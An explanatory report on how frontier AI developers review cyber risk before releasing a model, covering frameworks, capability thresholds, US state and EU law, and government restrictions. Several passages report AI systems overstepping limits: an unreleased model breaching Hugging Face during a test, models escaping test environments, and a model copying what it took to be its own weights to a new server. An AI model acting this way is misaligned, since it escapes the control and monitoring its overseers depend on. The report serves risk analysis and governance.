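# Assessing Cyber Risk Before Releasing a Frontier AI Model: What Developers Should Review and How Release Is Decided

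## What a pre-release cyber review covers and why it exists

In a pre-release cyber review, an AI developer works out how much a new model could add to cyberattacks, what protections it needs, and whether to release it. Developers do this for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some of these models can now find unknown software flaws and use them to break into systems with little human help. Reviewing a model before release lets the developer learn of such abilities before people who would misuse them do.

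Developers wrote most of the rules for these reviews themselves, in documents called frontier AI frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of six large developers, describes the usual parts: a company names the risks it worries about, sets capability levels that call for more scrutiny, tests its models against those levels, and adds protections when a model reaches one. The frameworks focus on large-scale harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and leaves lesser harms to the company's other safety work.

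A pre-release cyber review has to cover internal development and testing, because a model that can break into computers can do so from the developer's own test machines, months before any customer sees it. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before they apply any safety measures, to see the most it can do, again once the protections are in place, and again as close to release as possible, because late training can add ability.

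### The basic terms

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without going through the developer. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one stage of training. A checkpoint from midway through training lacks what the model learns later but may have most of its capabilities, so a developer that secures only the final weights may leave most of those capabilities open to theft.

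A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The glossary entry *Zero-Day Attack*, from the US standards institute NIST, applies the term to an attack that uses such a flaw in hardware, firmware or software. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working way to gain access or control through it. The target's defenses also matter. A hardened target is a system with strong, up-to-date security protections. A key test in several developers' frameworks is whether a model can defeat hardened targets, although the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on which protections qualify.

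The firm's safeguards are that its clerks ask callers to prove they live at the address, turn away suspicious jobs and keep a log. For an AI model, a safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from its abilities, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or limiting who can use it. Sooner or later, a burglar will still persuade a clerk to open someone else's door. The risk that remains despite the safeguards is called residual risk. A review estimates this risk rather than eliminating it, so that someone with authority can decide whether to accept it.

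### Why cyber ability is hard to govern

Finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it. Security professionals call such a skill dual-use, and nobody can edit the knowledge behind it so that it helps only defenders.

There is good evidence for both uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, says that in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. It also describes a case, reported by an AI developer in November 2025, in which an attacker used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. In written testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) reported that groups linked to China,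 Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in their operations, and that fairly unskilled criminals were making and selling AI-written ransomware.

It is less clear how much all this has changed the number of attacks. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI had mostly increased the speed or scale of familiar kinds of attack, and warned that a rise in recorded attacks might partly reflect better detection.

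Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology depends on how each side can use it. Defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, and the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools slows them down, while attackers can tolerate a tool that fails half the time. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* also describes organisations that take weeks to patch a flaw that an attacker could find and use within hours. Meserole expects the worst effects among small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers once ignored as not worth the effort. However, defenders who get a strong model early can find and fix flaws before attackers use them.

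A developer cannot resolve the misuse risk by removing a model's cyber skills, even where that is technically possible, because defenders would lose them too. Reviewers therefore have to consider whether the model has these skills, who should have access to them, and under what supervision.

A model's cyber ability grows even if its developer never sets out to build a hacking tool. It is a by-product of better coding and longer independent work, which nearly every customer wants. Repairing code requires a good deal of knowledge about how it breaks. Working independently for longer matters because a serious intrusion takes many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that fully autonomous attacks were held back because AI systems lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors. The same faults make an AI agent a poor software engineer, so developers have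 strong commercial reasons to remove them.

OpenAI's figures show how quickly this can happen. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. A successor built for coding scored 76% in November. OpenAI attributed the gains particularly to models working longer on their own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in April 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, but a new one could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests.

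People who study these numbers disagree about whether the rise has been steady. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, argues that nobody should have been surprised. Researchers forecast in early 2025 that the top score on a hard software-engineering benchmark would reach 87% a year later; the leading models began 2026 at around 80%, and Anthropic then reported 93% for its newest. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the same Anthropic model a "step-change" in building exploits. The Decoder reports that AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time of cyber capabilities from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two models then exceeded the faster estimate too.

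The two accounts are compatible, because a general coding score can rise predictably while a skill that needs several abilities at once, such as building exploits, stays beyond models and then develops quickly. If that is right, a smooth trend in coding scores is a poor guide to when cyber capabilities will jump. OpenAI took a cautious approach in December 2025, saying it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level of cyber capability in its framework.

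### Three routes to harm

OpenAI's framework divides safeguards into three groups, each addressing a different way a capable model can cause damage: protection against malicious users, protection against a misaligned model (one that doesn't behave as its developers intend), and security controls.

The most familiar risk is misuse by outsiders who get access to the released model and use it to carry out cyberattacks. Capability testing shows how much the model could help such a person. Safeguard tests, together with the decision about who gets access, show how much of that help they would actually get. A developer can argue that malicious users cannot get harmful help out of the model, that monitors will stop them before the damage grows too large, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Each argument needs separate evidence, because testing how well a model refuses harmful requests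 doesn't measure how well the developer vets users.

A model can also take unauthorised actions without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the agents responsible were running a cybersecurity test at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) mentions incidents at other leading developers in which models escaped safeguards and test environments.

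To address this risk, a review examines the security of the test environment, the controls on internal use, and the evidence that the model stays within its instructions. These checks are especially important because, as OpenAI points out, a model that can get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

The remaining route is theft, in which someone steals the weights and runs them without safeguards. The main defenses are protecting the weights and placing controls on insiders, meaning employees, contractors and partners with legitimate access. Rules about confidential findings also belong here, because a thorough review produces records of unrepaired flaws and safeguard failures, which an attacker might want nearly as much as the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* has experts review its own publications before release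 for a similar reason.

A developer can copy a model's abilities without its file by training another model on its outputs, a process called distillation. Meserole warns that the abilities carry over but the safeguards do not. Securing the file does not prevent distillation, so the defence is to detect suspicious patterns of use, which is part of access control.

A real case may fall into more than one of these categories. An insider can steal the weights and, in principle, so can the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. That demonstration is far from a real escape, but it is still a reason for the people who guard the weights and the people who monitor the model to share information.

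### Why a good result in one part can be worthless alone

A pre-release cyber review covers both how reliably a model refuses harmful cyber requests and how well its weights are protected from theft. If skilled testers spend weeks failing to get round the refusals, that can look like strong evidence for release, but it is not enough if a determined intruder could copy the weights from the server where they are stored.

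According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of closed models, those whose weights stay private, usually rely on changes made in training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of acceptable-use rules. A stolen copy is not subject to the classifiers, which run on the developer's machines, or to the enforcement, which works through the developer's accounts. It keeps the trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can change them. The thief can then use the model offline and without oversight, as users of openly downloadable models already can.

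The weeks of testing assumed that nobody could copy the model's weights, and that assumption was wrong. Strong refusals do not protect against misuse if the weights can be copied. OpenAI's framework lists releasing the weights among the changes that can make earlier reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards inapplicable. Theft has the same effect, but the developer does not choose it and may not know it has happened.

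Capability testing makes it even more important to protect models from theft. To see the most that an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean creating a separate variant. Someone who stole that version would have few, if any, refusals to remove.

### From voluntary frameworks to restricted releases

Pre-release cyber reviews are a recent practice. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when, as it later wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), models were far less capable than today's. The framework already contained the main ideas: OpenAI would release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would match its security to the model's risk to prevent theft. By February 2026, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published frameworks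 that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The commitments then began to affect products. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through the programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), and in August and September OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra. Companies and governments have been slower to reach agreement with each other. In April, the World Economic Forum could not point to any global rules on who should have access to such systems.

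### The questions a complete review must answer

The order of the steps matters because developers who write a threshold after seeing the results can fit it to them, and developers who decide on release before testing the safeguards can only guess how well those safeguards work.

1. Which laws and government requests apply before release, and what must the developer report, to whom and by when?
2. What level of ability would call for stronger protections, and did the developer write it down before testing began?
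3. Can staff test the model and use it internally without its reaching systems it has no permission to touch?
4. What can the model do in cybersecurity when testers make a serious effort to bring out its full ability?
5. Who could copy the weights, earlier checkpoints included, and what would stop them?
6. Which employees, contractors and partners could misuse their access, and how soon would anyone notice?
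7. Which trade secrets and sensitive findings must stay confidential, and can outsiders still check the work?
8. How well do the safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them, and which users should get which abilities?
9. How much residual risk is left, who has the authority to accept it, and what evidence would make them delay, restrict or withdraw the model?

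## Legal duties and government requests before release

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws on what a developer must do before releasing a frontier model. *California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so older summaries may be out of date. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 and that most of it takes effect in January 2027.

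The three state laws share so many definitions that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one template. They are mainly disclosure laws. A developer must write down how it manages catastrophic risk, publish the document, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

California chose this approach after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, and the ability to shut a model down completely. New York has since adopted the 72-hour limit, and Illinois has adopted both the limit and the audits.

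In all three states, a frontier model is one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a basic report at release and report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

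The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. Because the Act states its duties in general terms, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice in 2025, whose safety and security chapter explains how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show some other way that it complies.

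| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| **Who** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
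| **Publish or file** | Safety framework; report at release with summaries of risk assessments | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly audit | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing level; under the Code, a framework and a model report for the EU's AI Office |
| **Cyber risk** | Large-scale harm from cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Same | Same | The Code names cyber offence as one of four risks to assess |
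| **Weight security** | Framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights | Same | Same | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| **Internal use** | Framework must cover it; risk summary to the state every three months or on another schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | Assessment must cover risks from development as well as use |
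| **Incident report** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Imminent danger to life or limb** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the duties mean for a cyber review

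Each state lets the developer set its own capability thresholds and standards for securing model weights, but requires it to describe them and makes it a violation not to follow them. This gives the published framework some legal force, but it also rewards vagueness, because a framework that commits the company to little is easier to comply with. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

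It therefore matters which document a company treats as its legal framework. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for compliance but sets its thresholds in a separate Preparedness Framework. Someone checking OpenAI's review should see whether the promises in the Preparedness Framework also appear in the compliance document. If they don't, a state may find it harder to fine the company for breaking them, although all three states also forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

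A developer must publish the release report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so outsiders may not learn what the risk assessment found until customers already have access to the model. The report can be part of a system card, the safety and capability report that developers already publish with a model.

Under these laws, a developer deploys a model when it gives the model to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for evaluation. On that wording, a preview for a few trusted partners counts as deployment if the partners use the model for actual work, and the report is due at the preview rather than at the public launch.

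If a developer uses a model only internally, it does not have to publish anything about that model. It must still send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That is a long interval given how quickly models' cyber abilities have been growing.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap. It requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is a far lower threshold than in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. But for cyberattacks, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Unlike the clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the clause on cyberattacks doesn't cover a model that gives a person expert-level help. A criminal gang that used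 a model as a skilled assistant, and directed it throughout, could do billions of dollars of damage without clearly meeting the definition. A review limited to what the state laws require could therefore leave out the most familiar kind of misuse. The EU's Code is broader because it names cyber offence as a risk without requiring the model to act alone.

The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, will check whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, on the developer's premises if necessary. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer could comply fully with a weak framework, so a clean audit would not show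 that a model was safe to release.

California and Illinois also protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with their directors every quarter. The RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions.

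### When an incident report is due

All three states' reporting rules define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

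Under these rules, therefore, if a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable cyber model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe. By then it would be too late for the state to warn likely targets. The EU's Code is better because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

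To see how the deadlines work, suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 4 January 2027, that an intruder has copied a model's weights and used them in an attack that injured hospital patients. The injuries make this a critical safety incident.

- **New York and Illinois (72 hours):** the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 7 January. In Illinois it goes to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
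- **California (15 days):** the report is due by Tuesday, 19 January.
- **All three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (24 hours):** if the developer knows this from the start, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 5 January.

The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be later than when it discovers the incident. The warning can also go to a different body from the one that takes incident reports, so a developer should not assume that calling the police replaces reporting to the state.

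It is harder to tell when the reporting period begins if the facts emerge slowly. Suppose the company had strong evidence on 4 January but did not formally conclude that an incident had occurred until 11 January. In Illinois, the period begins when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief", so the deadline is still 7 January. New York's act sets 72 hours from that point or from a determination that an incident has occurred, and does not specify which applies if they differ. Counting from the determination would move the deadline to 14 January. A developer that also operates in Illinois would still have to report there by 7 January, and that is the safe date in New York too. California counts from "discovering" the incident, but the law does not define the word. If discovery meant formal confirmation, the report would be due on 26 January.

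In practice, a developer needs a record of when its staff first learned each important fact, because without one neither the company nor the state can tell whether a report was late. All three states allow a developer to amend a report, so it has little reason to wait for a complete investigation before filing.

### What the federal government adds

Congress has passed no comparable law. President Trump set federal policy in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted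 partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, though the law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order contains no criteria for that choice. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders will also find it hard to judge whether officials have set a sensible threshold.

The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for AI models. Later that month, however, the government restricted the release of models from two companies.

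On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs an export licence for particular items. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The government did not publish the letter, which made its legal basis hard to assess, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* shows. Commerce later authorised release to specific trusted partners.

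The GPT-5.6 case began when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed the request a day later, on 26 June, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities and was starting with a limited preview "at their request".

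Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that preview. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first, which would amount to a veto. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release, even though it had judged that Sol, the most capable model in the series, fell below "Critical", the highest cyber level in its own framework.

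The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The models became widely available on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, so the restriction lasted 13 days. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, but a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

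That may be legally correct, but OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor to withdraw two products. A company in that position has good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. A pre-release review should record who made such a request, under what authority, and what the developer agreed to do. Otherwise nobody can later tell how much the company acted on its own safety judgement and how much it wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

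### Whether a regulator can stop a release

None of the three state laws gives an official the power to stop a release because the model is dangerous. The attorney general can sue for a fine afterwards. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue line, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

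Developers don't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model in the EU, but under the AI Act the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. This power is most useful when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because a recall comes too late once thousands of other people have downloaded the weights.

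In the United States, the closest thing to a stop order has been the export-control letter to Anthropic. The Commerce Department relied on a power to control who receives sensitive goods and technology abroad. The government can use that power without showing that a model is unsafe for the public or saying how the developer could make it safe.

The case for a power to stop releases is that disclosure leaves the decision with the company that profits from the release. A fine does not undo a serious cyberattack, and nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. Another argument is that the government showed in June 2026 that it is willing to intervene without such a law, in which case it need not publish its reasons or apply the same test to everyone.

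In its announcement of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI argued that this kind of government access process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. This objection is serious because a delay holds back defenders as well as attackers. A regulator would also need enough expertise to judge the evidence independently, whereas in the GPT-5.6 case the developer's own staff were available to explain it. Officials could also use the power to favour some companies or customers over others.

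The objections about delay and favouritism are much stronger against an open-ended power than against a narrow one with published criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal to a court. But a regulator who could act only at the point of release would still have had no authority over the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, because that model was unreleased.

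## Setting capability thresholds before the tests are run

A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer promises stronger protections. The promise is most useful if the developer makes it before anyone knows how the next model will score. By the time the results arrive, the company has paid for the training and may have a launch date, and everyone involved knows which result would cause a delay. Suppose testers find that a model can break into three of ten well-protected practice systems. A threshold of "three or more" would clearly require the stronger protections, but if the developer wrote only "many", someone could argue that three is not enough.

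Setting thresholds before testing also has a practical benefit, because safeguards take time to build and engineers need to know which abilities they are preparing for. OpenAI said it revised its framework in April 2025 partly because protecting stronger models would take more planning across the company than measuring them had.

A developer can replace an outdated test and still keep the capability threshold that the test was meant to detect. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because such tests can miss new risks or be more cautious than the threshold requires. That is a fair objection to committing to one benchmark, which may become too easy for models within months.

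Developers sometimes have good reasons to move the threshold itself. Anthropic had first chosen a level of ability to copy itself and keep running on its own at which a model would require stronger safeguards. In the same 2024 revision, the company decided that reaching this level would no longer trigger those safeguards automatically, but would prompt further evaluation and speed up work on preparing them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change like this comes from better understanding or from a model getting close to the threshold, so it helps if the developer dates and explains the change before the next round of tests.

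### From a threat model to a threshold

A threat model describes who might attack, what they would attack, what stops them now, and what an AI model would change. The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and working backwards. Developers can study past disasters, such as the Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017, or hold workshops with AI researchers and security specialists. They then write scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws exploited, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

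Developers next need to find the bottlenecks, the steps where attackers now fail or spend the most skill, time or money. They usually divide an attack into stages using an existing scheme, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A model that helps only with the easy stages adds little risk, but one that gets attackers past the stage where most of them give up can add a great deal, even if it is mediocre at everything else.

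Suppose a small criminal group wants to shut down a regional water company. The company installs security updates promptly, so published flaws are of little use to the group, and none of its members can find a new one. A model that removed this bottleneck would add serious risk, so the developer might set the threshold at "enables people with basic technical training to find and use a new flaw in fully updated industrial software". Testers then know which capability to measure and how skilled the test users should be.

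The same threshold makes little sense if the attacker is a state intelligence agency. The agency already employs people who find new flaws, but it is limited by how few it has. A threshold for that attacker would be based on how many operations the model could run at once, and a trial with novices would reveal almost nothing about that number.

Most published thresholds concern attackers with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such groups may gain less from the tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms. Meserole testified that groups linked to four governments have already used AI agents in their operations, which is hard to reconcile with the point about norms. The Forum also leaves open how to compare a model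 that makes thousands of novices slightly more dangerous with one that lets a single attacker cause enormous harm.

Developers could base thresholds on computing power or risk instead of ability. The state laws use the computing power spent on training, which is easy to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger. Risk is what ultimately matters, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Most companies use abilities as a compromise. The Forum suggests using computing power as a first signal that a model needs attention, then comparing the model with an earlier one to see whether it is materially more capable.

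The Forum found two recurring thresholds across its members' frameworks. A model crosses the first if it gives people with limited expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and the second if it carries out a whole attack without human intervention.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition includes two ways of doing this:

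- automating whole operations, from beginning to end, against reasonably hardened targets; or
- automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, meaning those that would be useful in a real operation.

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- equipped with tools but with no human intervening, it can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits, and can do so in many critical systems that are in real use and hardened; or
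- it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, from beginning to end, when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's threat model for the High level is that automation could multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At the Critical level, the concern is unprecedented attacks, in which one person or group could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

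Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it to outsiders. It also needs strong security controls during development, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. At this level, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be good enough.

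### How other developers draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum recorded the following thresholds in February 2026. It compared only its own members, which do not include xAI. Companies revise their frameworks often, so a reviewer should check for newer versions.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Target | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | A moderately skilled person, for example with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security | Not specified | Give material help, beyond public research and tools, in finding new high-value flaws and automating their exploitation |
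| **Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1** | Not specified | Not specified | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| **Meta, Cyber 1** | Nobody; the attack is automated | A corporate-scale environment protected by best practice, for example fully patched | Compromise it from beginning to end |
| **Meta, Cyber 2** | Nobody; the attack is automated | Popular, current software that follows security best practice | Find critical zero-days and exploit them reliably before defenders can find and patch them |
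| **Meta, Cyber 3** | Not specified | Individuals or companies | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale, long-running fraud and scams |

Meta's Cyber 1 is the easiest of these to test, because engineers can build a network that fits the description and see whether the model can break in. Google DeepMind's level is the hardest, because it specifies no attacker, target or bottleneck and depends on an estimate of expected harm. Testers would need a separate threat model before they could design a test.

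Amazon's and Meta's thresholds can shift without anyone rewriting them. Amazon compares its model with publicly available tools. As those tools improve, including downloadable AI models, the same model gives less extra help and could drop below the threshold. OpenAI limits this problem when it decides which dangers to track by using what people could do without frontier AI as the baseline, such as with the tools available in 2021. Meta's Cyber 2 threshold depends on how fast defenders work. This is realistic, because a flaw does less damage if defenders fix it first, but it lets a company argue that a dangerous model is below the threshold because defenders will soon be using it too.

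Different companies could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model. For example, a model that turns a competent student into an effective attacker but needs the student's guidance throughout would probably cross Amazon's threshold, and Google DeepMind's if the expected harm were large enough. It would not cross Meta's Cyber 1 or Cyber 2, which require automation, and it would reach OpenAI's High only on a broad reading. Readers need to know which threshold a company means when it reports that a model is "below threshold".

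### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, dated July 2026, lists four capability thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers the automation of research and development.

This gap is recent. On 13 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed a cyber entry for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its policy 11 days later. In April, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's cyber abilities.

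The policy does not explain why cyber is missing, though it gives general reasons for a looser approach. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet describe in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. It therefore wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead of working through a fixed list of controls. It also wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and its examples of catastrophe are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

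That high bar may be why cyber is absent, but Anthropic doesn't say so. The other reasons don't explain the omission, because Anthropic wrote flexible thresholds for biology and could have done the same for cyber. It handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance documents, so anyone reviewing its cyber commitments should read those too.

Cyber abilities nevertheless affect much of what the company does. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that the company's 186-page risk report had no chapter or formal rating for offensive cyber. It also said that cyber led to more changes in the document than any other factor, affecting the sections on monitoring, data retention, distillation and the security of the weights. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" mainly because of what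 a model did during a cybersecurity evaluation.

That change of rating shows a gap in Anthropic's policy. The policy covers a model that attacks systems on its own initiative, because that is misalignment, but none of its four thresholds covers a criminal who directs a model to attack them. The closest provision is at the threshold for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. That would include cyberattacks, but it applies only once a model can do the work of the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also makes this recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone.

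A written threshold doesn't guarantee more caution. Anthropic acted on cyber risk without one, and according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* it held back a later model, Mythos 5, from general release until stronger safeguards were ready. OpenAI has detailed thresholds but released its most capable cyber model within days of placing it at the top level. Still, Anthropic could have released its models without breaking any cyber threshold in its policy, and outsiders have no stated level against which to judge its next decision. Restoring a cyber threshold, even a loosely worded one, would fix this with little effort.

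### Vague words and cautious ones

Several published thresholds depend on undefined words, such as "significant", "hardened" and "many", which makes it hard to compare companies. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers must use their own judgement about how much help is "significant".

OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how open these words are to interpretation. When OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that the model was Critical, its published evidence included benchmark results and expert tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Two products are not obviously "many" systems, but one browser can run on millions of machines, and the definition doesn't specify whether to count products or machines.

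OpenAI also described the model as able to work "without a person guiding each step". The framework's phrase, "without human intervention", is stricter, because a model that needed a hint every few hours could fit OpenAI's description without meeting the framework's definition. The looser reading was the cautious one for Astra because it placed the model at the higher level. But a company under pressure to release could use the strict reading to keep a dangerous model below that level.

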